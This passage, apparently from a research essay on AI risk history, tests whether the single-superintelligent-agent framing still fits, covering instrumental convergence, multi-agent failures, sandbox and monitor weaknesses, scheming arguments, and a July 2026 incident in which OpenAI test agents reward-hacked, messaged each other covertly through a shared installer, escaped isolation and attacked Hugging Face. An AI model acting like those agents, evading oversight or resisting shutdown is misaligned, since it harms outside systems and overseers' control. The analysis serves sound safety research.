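| Same as the last | 2 years | 512 times |
| Twice the last | 10 years | 2 times |
| Three times the last | 113 years | 2 times |

In the first row each design takes half as long as the one before:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 2 years

When the leader finishes its tenth design, it works 1,024 times as fast as the original machine and the rival has finished only one design, so the lead is decisive. In the other two rows the same lead is minor, because the rival matches each of the leader's designs six months later and is never more than one step behind.

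Bostrom made the general point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In what Bostrom called a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started. It might then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades, several projects would probably advance together.

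The argument also works only if rivals can't copy the leader's designs and the leader uses its speed to keep them behind. Bostrom gave a reason to expect this in the singleton note, where he argued that a leader could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up.

### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems with very different goals would behave alike in several dangerous ways. He gave a short version in a 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a chess robot:

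1. Improving itself would help the robot win every later game, so it has a reason to do so.
2. A careless change could alter its goals, so it first has to make them explicit.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so it has a reason to remove them.
4. A robot with different goals would win fewer games, so it has a reason to protect the ones it has.
5. A robot that somebody has switched off wins no games, so it has a reason to prevent that.
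6. More energy, matter and computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to take them from others.

Omohundro supported the third step with a theorem from economics. An agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent that breaks those conditions can end up worse off by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle. If each journey costs 50 dollars, he will be back where he started after three journeys, 150 dollars poorer.

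Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with almost any final goal would share certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. Omohundro called these goals drives, meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". People still dispute how far they apply to real systems.

The argument considers each system separately and doesn't depend on how many there are. Omohundro did discuss other agents, saying that economic competitors and rival species push an agent towards rationality by exploiting its mistakes. He also described a case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent might add a desire for revenge to its own goals and let its rivals know, to deter them from attacking. Instrumental convergence may even be a reason to study many agents, because they would all want the same resources.

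### Hanson's objection

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson challenged the idea that self-improvement would lead to a single winner, in a blog debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its own tools to improve them until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

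Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team make better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team never became especially productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why people should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to take over the world if UberTool could not.

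He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap is larger if a few crucial choices determine quality, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It is smaller if firms buy parts from each other, share standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily. If he was right, the rival in the worked example could copy the leader's designs and would not fall 512 times behind.

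Yudkowsky accepted every condition on the list and added others, including how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. He thought this speed, together with the advantage of earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. One of its fifteen chapters covers multipolar outcomes, in which several powers share control after the takeoff, but most of the discussion of control and values concerns a single system. Burden and colleagues think the book's publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

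### Testing the story

| Text | What the author took for granted | Part played by the single machine |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Separate machines might come into conflict | Recommendation |
| Good, 1965 | Machines can design better machines | Simplification |
| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware will keep improving | Only one of several routes |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | An agent has a measure of success | Simplification |
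| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Nobody can restrain the AI by force | Conclusion from speed, then a starting point for design |
| Bostrom, 2003 | A loosely connected group isn't an intellect | Conclusion from speed, with help from the definition |
| Bostrom, 2005 | The trend towards larger organisations will continue | Conclusion about world order, whether or not a machine rules |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Advanced systems pursue goals | Simplification |
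| Hanson, 2008 | Progress needs many small insights | Rejected |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The takeoff may be fast | Conclusion if it is fast, and the starting point for most of the work on control |

The first three claims in the critics' story are false as they stand. Several early writers pictured many machines, most of those who expected a single machine gave reasons, and Hanson disagreed with them openly. The fourth claim, that later researchers worked mostly on the single-machine case, may well be true, but these texts can't establish it because it concerns how hundreds of other people spent their time.

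The record also doesn't fit the defenders' simple story, in which the founders reasoned carefully from first principles to the single machine. People were already imagining a single AI project in 1993, before most of these arguments appeared, and Bostrom's definition ruled out loosely connected groups before he gave any argument about speed. His one chapter on multipolar outcomes doesn't show that the field gave the subject proper attention.

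The corrected history is less embarrassing for the field than the critics' version, but more useful to the critics. It suggests that the case for a single superintelligent agent relied heavily on a fast takeoff, so anyone who doubts that the takeoff would be fast has a reason to question the agenda built on that assumption.

### Four explanations

What the early writers argued doesn't fully explain why the picture of a single superintelligent agent lasted. The main possible explanations are the tools of decision theory, science fiction, transhumanist circles and the argument from a fast takeoff itself.

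Decision theory probably helps to explain why the machine acquired a fixed goal. According to Gizmodo, Good was a Bayesian statistician, so he knew many of its tools, yet the machines in his 1962 essay learn by reinforcement and don't maximise a utility function. By 2008 Omohundro expected almost any advanced system to have a utility function and protect it. But decision theory doesn't explain why there should be only one machine, because game theory deals with several agents and Omohundro used it too. We could test the explanation further by checking whether economists picture competing systems more often than computer scientists do, as it predicts. Hanson pictures them, but he is only one economist.

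Science fiction supplied some of the interest in superintelligence, since Good recommended it and Vinge wrote it. To show that it also supplied the idea of a single superintelligent agent, a critic could look for features of fictional AIs that appear in the arguments without being needed there. Scholars of old manuscripts detect copying in a similar way, by finding the same mistakes in two texts. The most obvious feature to look for is a machine's resentment of its makers, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom took care to remove it. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, and Bostrom warned against expecting superintelligence to have human motives.

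The transhumanist circles were small. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas with Vinge and Yudkowsky on a mailing list. On the Extropians' list that year, Bostrom was already defending his interest in singletons against Yudkowsky's view that the period after the singularity could take care of itself. Yudkowsky (2001) announced his book on the same list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* Of the ten works Bostrom cited in the 2003 paper, two were his own, two were Yudkowsky's and none was an AI textbook.

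Membership of these circles helps to explain who read whom, but not the belief in a single winner. Hanson belonged to the same circles and rejected that belief, and Good had wanted a single oracle decades earlier. The best test would be to see what people pictured when they thought about the subject without having read this group's work.

If the idea of a single superintelligent agent came from the argument for a fast takeoff, people who expected a fast takeoff should also have expected a single agent, and people who doubted one should have doubted the other. Yudkowsky expected both, and Hanson expected neither. Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff made a single winner more likely. But these are only three people, and someone who already pictured a single machine might have found a fast takeoff easier to believe.

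Better evidence would come from researchers who grew more sympathetic to a slower takeoff after its supporters published their arguments. If these researchers had pictured a single superintelligent agent because they expected a fast takeoff, they should then have moved some of their work towards worlds with many AI systems. If they kept studying the single agent, then training, habit or the people around them probably explain that focus better than the argument from speed does. Their later papers and grant applications would show which they did.

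## Whether the single-agent framing still fits AI systems

Researchers may have kept the picture of a single superintelligent agent out of habit and still have been right to keep it. That depends on how well it describes the AI systems that companies now build and sell. The single-agent framing, which poses AI risk as the problem of one highly capable system with its own goals, combines several assumptions:

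- An AI system can pursue goals that nobody intended.
- The dangerous system will be far more capable than people.
- Researchers can find out what they need to know by studying one system at a time.
- One system will get so far ahead that the others hardly matter.

Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the rest.

### Services and patchworks

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He preferred to look at the tasks AI systems perform. He expected companies to build more and more AI services, with agents as one kind of product among others, until these services covered nearly everything, including the development of new services. AI would still speed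 up its own improvement, but through research spread over many systems rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself.

Drexler didn't think such a world would be safe, because services could help criminals and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. But he argued that a system of many agents doesn't behave like one big agent, and that collusion between highly intelligent question-answering systems is easy to disrupt. People in the field discussed his proposal. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services (2019)*, a blog post whose author had talked with Drexler over several months, is sceptical of many of his conclusions but calls the ideas well worth engaging with.

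As Drexler expected, companies sell AI as a service for translation, programming and much else. But he thought broad abilities were best built from narrow ones, and today a single general model provides most of these services. He also thought generally intelligent agents offered "no compelling value", but companies now compete to sell the most general agents they can make.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea of distributed intelligence. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, an agent writing a financial report asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and another to run code that looks for trends. They expect demand for specialised agents to last, because businesses often choose a cheap model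 that is good enough over the best one. Shared technical standards already help agents find and use each other's skills. A better program for coordinating them could suddenly make the whole network more capable, and people might not notice, because no single system would have changed.

The financial report is a weak example because a single model with all three tools could write it. None of the agents could write it alone only because each had one tool. Supporting the hypothesis requires tasks that a group can do but one well-equipped agent can't. Tomašev and colleagues themselves propose a similar test, which is to look for networks that routinely solve a wide range of problems that no member can solve.

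They recommend four layers of defence, on the principle that no single measure is likely to be enough:

1. **Market design.** Agents deal with each other in a controlled market whose rules and prices reward safe behaviour. Vetted gateways separate it from the open internet, and people check what agents produce before it affects anything outside.
2. **Baseline agent safety.** Developers make each agent safe individually.
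3. **Monitoring and oversight.** Overseers watch the whole network, including for abilities that only the group has.
4. **Regulatory mechanisms.** Regulation backs up the other layers.

Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers work well together if they mostly fail for different reasons. This condition matters a great deal. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But suppose that one time in a hundred a single cause defeats all four at once. The chance that everything fails is then

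0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about one in a hundred, which is a hundred times worse. A flaw in a widely used model could be such a cause, if both the agents and the programs that monitor them run on that model.

### Groups of well-behaved agents

A group can also do damage without becoming especially intelligent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI systems into three kinds, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* defines. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, for example to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions behind such failures, including unequal information, trouble making commitments, and emergent agency, in which a group begins to act like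 an agent itself.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, blame the way developers train AI. They call it solipsistic because developers treat the rest of the world as something that won't react. The standard model of an agent that acts step by step, a Markov decision process, contains a fixed probability P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Once a company releases the agent, people, institutions and other AI systems adjust to its policy π, and the probabilities change:

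P<sub>π</sub>(s′|s, a) ≠ P(s′|s, a)

An agent that exploits people's habits gives them a reason to change, so it may do worse in the world than it did in training. Trivedi and colleagues think that more capable agents will provoke stronger reactions.

In one thought experiment, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty. Better systems wouldn't solve this, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose phantom bookings give a service's own customers 3 points and take 2 points from each rival's customers. Each service then does better by making them, whatever the others do. When all three make them, each service's customers gain 3 points and lose 4, leaving them 1 point worse off than if no service had. Yet each system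 has done what its developers and users wanted, which is the usual meaning of alignment.

A defender could reply that a system with better values would count the losses to other people and refuse. It would, but its customers would then lose 4 points and gain nothing, and many would probably move to a rival, so the services need a rule that binds all three.

Similar things already happen with much simpler systems. Trivedi and colleagues point to pricing algorithms that learn, without communicating, to charge more than a competitive market would allow, and to the instability of automated trading. These cases show that the effect is real, but not that it could cause a catastrophe.

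Another of their examples involves no conflict between AI systems. Young radiologists learn from scans that an AI system has marked, older ones get out of practice, and the system learns from doctors who have stopped disagreeing with it. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a similar process across whole societies, which they called gradual disempowerment. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and government because these no longer depend on human work, even if no AI system seized power. The idea is hard to test, since people might lose control gradually over years without any event that researchers could point to. But if it is right, making each system obedient would not be enough to prevent that loss.

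### Checking the methods

Tomašev and colleagues say that developers of most current safety methods had "a single powerful A(G)I entity in mind", and they name five such methods. The claim could mean that researchers apply each method to one model at a time, which is usually true. It could also mean that the methods work only if there is just one powerful system, which would be much more serious but doesn't follow from the first reading.

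| Method | How it works | Does it need a single system? | What it can miss in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer | No | Harm that appears only when many answers combine |
| Constitutional AI | The model criticises and revises its answers using written principles | No | Agents that each keep to the principles and do damage together |
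| Process supervision | Developers reward good steps of reasoning, not only good final answers | No | A harmful project divided into harmless-looking steps |
| Value alignment | Researchers work out which values a system should act on | No | Systems that faithfully serve people with opposed interests |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A program reads the reasoning that a model writes out and flags signs of danger | No | A plan that no single agent writes out |

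The stronger reading of the claim is false for all five methods, because every copy of a trained model keeps its training, however many copies there are. The weaker reading is correct, and the last column shows why it still matters.

Two other parts of safety work depend more heavily on the single-agent framing. Developers test what a model can do and choose safeguards based on the results, so if a group of models can do more than any one of them, the safeguards may be too weak. Developers also run agents in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what an agent can reach. Giving each agent a separate sandbox provides little protection if the agents can talk to each other.

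### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant each agent to work alone, and many had tasks that were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

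The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the work to AI programs they describe as often unreliable, so some of their counts are rough. They base their claims about the agents' motives mostly on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents developed ways to reserve shared equipment and veto each other's plans, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The investigators thought the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't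 have reached alone.

Agents also picked up goals from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that it should not harm outside systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. But the group did not act like a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Some read the message board and refused to join in.

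Much of this supports the single-agent framing. Agents with impossible tasks were usually looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. If they had stopped and reported that the task was broken, they would have had no reason to go looking. OpenAI calls this cheating "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, and researchers have studied it in single systems for years.

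Other findings count against studying one system at a time. A test of one isolated agent would probably have underestimated what these agents could do. The evidence is not conclusive, because METR says some milestones may have been easier than they looked and coordination may have distracted the agents as well as helped them. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were after, and they didn't need one because they already had a way to produce the correct answers. They spent days trying to fool a further check that OpenAI wasn't running.

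The incident doesn't confirm the patchwork hypothesis either. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal OpenAI model, so the agents divided up the work without having very different skills. They didn't belong to competing firms, and they didn't trade in a market, though they exchanged a few favours. The incident is also a warning about the first layer of defence that Tomašev and colleagues propose. OpenAI had cut these agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got out through the one service it had left open to them.

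Chain-of-thought monitoring does better. OpenAI says the monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was judging its own monitors in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and it hadn't run any on these tests. Still, the agents wrote openly about the "swarm", so a monitor that read one agent at a time could have detected what the group was doing.

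### Three defences of the framing

Defenders of the single-agent framing can say that the 1,200 agents were one agent running 1,200 times, much as Good thought that closely linked machines could count as one. METR's investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because copies of the same model working on similar tasks share much of their context. They saw no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. Tomašev and colleagues also expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting goals. If copies behave alike, researchers can learn about all of them by studying one.

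However, copies of a model can behave differently when they have different tasks and have read different things. These agents mistook each other's identities often enough that some began to sign their messages cryptographically. An agent that refuses a user's request may do the same thing after reading hundreds of messages from agents that are already doing it. So researchers who study one copy also have to study how it behaves among others. If the copies do all behave alike, they will also share their faults, which makes several layers of defence more likely to fail together.

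A better defence is that each agent has to be safe in any case. Tomašev and colleagues agree, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting up a forbidden message board. A test of a few agents would probably miss this. Among 10,000 agents, we would expect about 10 to do it, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If developers can reduce the risk per agent to 1 in 100,000, the chance that any of the 10,000 does it falls to about 10 per cent. Work on single agents therefore becomes more valuable as their numbers grow. An improvement of that size may be possible, because OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack its infrastructure in the same kind of test could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

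But a 10 per cent chance of another such incident is still high, and the calculation leaves out how far the trouble spreads once one agent starts it. In July a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. Researchers have to study the group to learn why its use spread so fast. Safer individual agents also wouldn't help with the phantom bookings, because every system involved already does what its owner wants.

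The last defence of the single-agent framing is that recent progress has come largely from single frontier models. Tomašev and colleagues supported the patchwork hypothesis by observing that most models could only manage software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of 16 hours or more, and said that it couldn't measure reliably beyond that. This weakens the patchwork hypothesis because one model achieved it without a network of specialists, and if a single model can soon do nearly everything, AGI won't need to emerge from such a network.

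Better single models don't make crowds less important, though, because companies can run the same model as thousands of agents, so each improvement to the model also improves the crowd. Companies also train models to work in groups. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of that training.

### How much of the framing survives

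The assumption that AI systems can pursue goals nobody intended has held up well, and the July incident is strong evidence for it. Research on why a single model cheats at an impossible task addresses a large part of what went wrong.

The assumption that the dangerous system will be far more capable than people looks too narrow. OpenAI's agents misunderstood how their own test was scored and came into conflict over shared files, but they were skilled at breaking into computers and got into two companies' systems. This is a reason to study weaker systems as well as much more capable ones, which would presumably be more dangerous.

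Studying one system at a time still makes sense for much of training. But it is a poor way to judge what agents can do together or whether a sandbox will contain them, and it can't reveal a conflict between systems that each serve their owners faithfully.

The assumption that one system will leave the others far behind fits the present worst. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom's claim was about the future, so the present market can't refute it. An agenda that covers only a world with one dominant system relies on a fast takeoff.

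This leaves the critics with a narrower complaint than the one they often make. They have no good reason to ask people to stop working on the alignment of single systems, but they can reasonably ask researchers to repeat single-agent tests with many copies that can communicate, and ask how much of the field's effort goes to conflicts between systems with different owners. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. This applies a single-agent method to a group problem, but OpenAI can't train other companies' models.

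## Testing whether old concepts survive by inertia

AI risk researchers developed several of their ideas, including that of a single superintelligent agent, before present systems existed. Companies now build AI by deep learning. They take a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and gradually change the weights until the network does well on its training examples. Developers don't write the network's goals in directly, but much of the vocabulary of AI risk dates from a time when people expected that they would.

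Some of the sharpest complaints that old concepts survive by inertia come from alignment researchers. Alex Turner wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, in which developers let a system try things and strengthen whatever earns a high score, called the reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says the field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas" and estimates that they have wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours, thousands of them his own. He argues that these ideas have probably influenced which problems researchers choose, even those who disagree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Other insiders make the opposite complaint, that the field gave up its hardest early questions.

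Turner is describing inertia, which keeps a concept in use because people already use it and not because it still earns its place.

### Four questions

Age alone isn't evidence of inertia, since a good concept can be old. Four questions are more useful:

1. What did the people who introduced the concept assume?
2. Does the assumption hold for trained neural networks?
3. Do researchers who use the concept still find things out?
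4. Would anyone who started from today's systems invent it?

A concept can fail some of these tests and still be worth keeping. James Watt used horsepower to compare steam engines with the horses they would replace. Car buyers no longer need that comparison, and nobody would invent the unit today, but it still measures engine power correctly. An old concept does harm when researchers rely on an outdated assumption behind it to decide what to study.

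People misremember what they used to think, so what researchers wrote at the time is better evidence of their assumptions than what they say now. Researchers who look only for what a concept describes will usually find some of it, just as engineers who check a chemical plant only for leaks will usually find leaks. Nobody can rerun history to see which concepts would appear again, but it helps to ask which ones newcomers from machine learning needed before they had read the old texts.

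### The utility function that someone must write correctly

People in Yudkowsky's circle described an AI's goal as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and feared that programmers would get the formula slightly wrong. In a 2007 parable by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, a wish that would be granted if she were thrown out of a window. In 2017 Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the example of the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

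Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He grants that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, but he reads MIRI as expecting it to be hard to produce a function that people could openly consult and that rated outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. GPT-4 came close, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer. He restated the point more simply a year later, writing that many people around 2015 expected a machine to follow a flawed goal to the letter, whereas language models usually do what the user means.

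Yudkowsky replied that the parable was about how much information has to end up inside an AI, not what an AI could understand. Even with a perfect judge of outcomes, people would still face the harder task of getting an AI to pursue what the judge approves. If the judge were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett answered that people could probably keep control of the judging, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it.

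Barnett has good evidence for his claim about the history. He quotes a page from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment. The page suggests that a function giving "our true intended notion of value" would probably solve the whole problem. But that function was meant for a superintelligence and would have to be far more exact than GPT-4. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded a different point, that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be so good at language so early.

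Part of the dispute is about how much the complexity of human values matters. If developers had no influence over an AI's goal, it would get one more or less at random, and a goal that takes N bits to describe would turn up with a probability of about 1/2<sup>N</sup>. For a goal of only 20 bits, that is about one in a million, so the AI would almost certainly have the wrong goal even if human values were simple. Complexity makes a large difference only if developers have some influence over the goal, but not much. In practice, they can train networks to compute extremely complicated functions, including reasonable moral judgements, so researchers who worry about writing such a function down are focusing on a problem that training has made easier. The open question is whether those judgements govern what the network does.

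The open question remains unsettled. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to speed up its trials. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked GPT-4o to suppose it had that aim, and then whether it would do this. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because he asked the model for an opinion and gave it nothing to do. A model can state the right principle and then fail to act on it, as the OpenAI agent did in July 2026 when it gave way to another agent's "GO".

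Developers also still write down goals in the scoring rules for reinforcement learning. Thorstad gives two examples of such rules failing in simple systems. One agent lost points for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another had to stack a red block on a blue one and earned its score from the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on its end. The old worry describes these failures well if it is about the score for one task, not a formula for everything people value.

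### Reward as the system's goal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He argued that an intelligent enough system would take control of the signal instead of doing its task, a behavior researchers call wireheading. He concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to give AI good values.

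Turner calls this nonsense. In the methods that companies use on language models, the training program uses the reward to decide how far to change the weights. The simplest method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992:

change in weights = α × (r − b) × g

Here r is the reward for an answer, b is a baseline such as the average reward, α is a small constant, and g is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. If α is 0.01 and b is 0.5, an answer with a reward of 1 moves the weights by 0.005g, which makes the network more likely to repeat it. An answer with a reward of 0 moves them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Nothing in the formula requires the network to know that r exists or to want it, just as water can settle at the lowest point it can reach without wanting to be low. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in 2023 about networks that learn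 to predict text.

Turner also notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of method Bostrom's argument counted against, became one of the best tools for making language models behave. He guesses that the mistake began with control engineers in the 1950s, who reasonably spoke of minimising costs. Reinforcement learning researchers then began saying that agents maximise reward, and Bostrom repeated it. Turner's case rests on the formula, so it doesn't depend on whether this guess about the mistake's origin is right.

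Readers of the essay defended Bostrom by pointing out that he had been describing other algorithms, such as those in programs that learn backgammon by improving their estimates of each position. Some programs also search through possible moves, and with enough search, a chess program will give up pieces whenever that actually leads to the reward for winning. Turner replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, was still extremely good without search, so most of its skill came from what it had learned.

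Other readers said that researchers had known about the formula for years and had deliberately pictured perfect reward-maximisers. Ideal agents are easier to reason about, and some of the most impressive systems of the mid-2010s did search for the highest-scoring action. One of these defenders admitted that the guess about which methods would win had turned out wrong. That makes the old assumption a reasonable mistake, which is a kinder verdict than Turner's, but it doesn't excuse anyone who kept relying on the assumption afterwards.

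One reader of Turner's later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, raised a different objection. The reader argued that many people would wirehead if they reliably could, since they already take addictive drugs and overeat food that manufacturers have made unusually rewarding. Turner accepts that this is the strongest argument against him. Brains learn partly from reward, and people often end up caring about something close to it.

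Turner's claim is also narrower than his title, since it covers networks that learn to predict text and then receive a little reinforcement learning. When a reader asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks with checkable results, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Companies have since used this kind of training much more, so his reassurance now applies to fewer of the systems that matter.

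### Instrumental convergence

Thorstad finds three claims of increasing strength in instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea behind Omohundro's drives:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many agents will therefore seek power.
- They will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but people usually defend only the weaker ones. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar point about "goal-directedness". Companies may want systems that reliably finish their tasks but don't try to control everything that could affect the result.

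In 2021 Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. They defined the power of a state as the agent's ability, on average, to do well from there under many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best plan starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ measures how much the agent cares about the future, and E is the average over reward functions. They proved that states offering more options tend to have more power. Here "tend" means that this holds for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards as the reverse does.

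A small invented example illustrates the theorem. An agent can either shut itself down or enter a room containing three states, and it will settle in whichever state has the highest reward. If each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent will prefer the room three times out of four, because shutting down is only one state.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, then by the same reasoning the agent chooses Dreamland nine times out of twelve. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a clever agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. In that case the number of states is not a good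 guide to what agents prefer, and the theorem shows little about shutdown either.

Thorstad also objects that even if agents do resist shutdown, it doesn't follow that they want to disempower anyone. He adds that shuffling an agent's rewards shows what it would do with other values, but training gave it particular values rather than drawing them at random.

Turner now agrees with much of this, and describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He makes the same objection to a popular argument that AI systems will scheme, meaning pretend to share our aims while secretly pursuing their own. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because many more possible goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Turner answers with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function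 that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, but it generalises.

Evan Hubinger, a leading defender of the scheming argument, replied that he had been counting the settings of a network's weights that lead to each behaviour, or using a theoretical measure of simplicity, and had never meant to count functions. Turner says nobody understands networks well enough to count those settings. If Turner is right, neither side can yet say from theory how likely scheming is.

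### Borrowed analogies and vocabulary

Old assumptions can also survive in a comparison. Yudkowsky often argues that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so training an AI for one thing will probably produce an AI that wants another. Pope, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent, objected that this compares the wrong things. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and each child then learned afresh from its surroundings. Developers directly adjust the weights that hold what the system has learned. Moving from the savannah to the city was therefore like training a new copy of a system on different data, rather than using a finished system somewhere new.

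He explains people's taste for ice cream in the same way. Eating it triggers a reward, and people come to want more. The lesson is that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, although Pope admits this is difficult when they use learned reward functions that they don't fully understand. This explanation may fit the unauthorised messages of July, if they did result from OpenAI's training in delegation.

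The 2022 essay "Simulators", by a writer using the name janus, criticised the older vocabulary for AI systems, which sorted them into agents, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools. Janus argued that a network trained only to predict text is none of these. It can continue a text in the voice of a general, a liar or a child, and any goals belong to the character rather than to the network. Someone who asks what such a network wants is relying on an assumption from the older vocabulary.

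Janus's criticism of how people talked about GPT-3 was a good one. It fits the agents of 2026 less well, since companies have trained them to play a steady character and finish long tasks. The word "simulator" could itself survive by inertia if people keep using it for systems it no longer fits.

### Whether new findings confirm the old concepts

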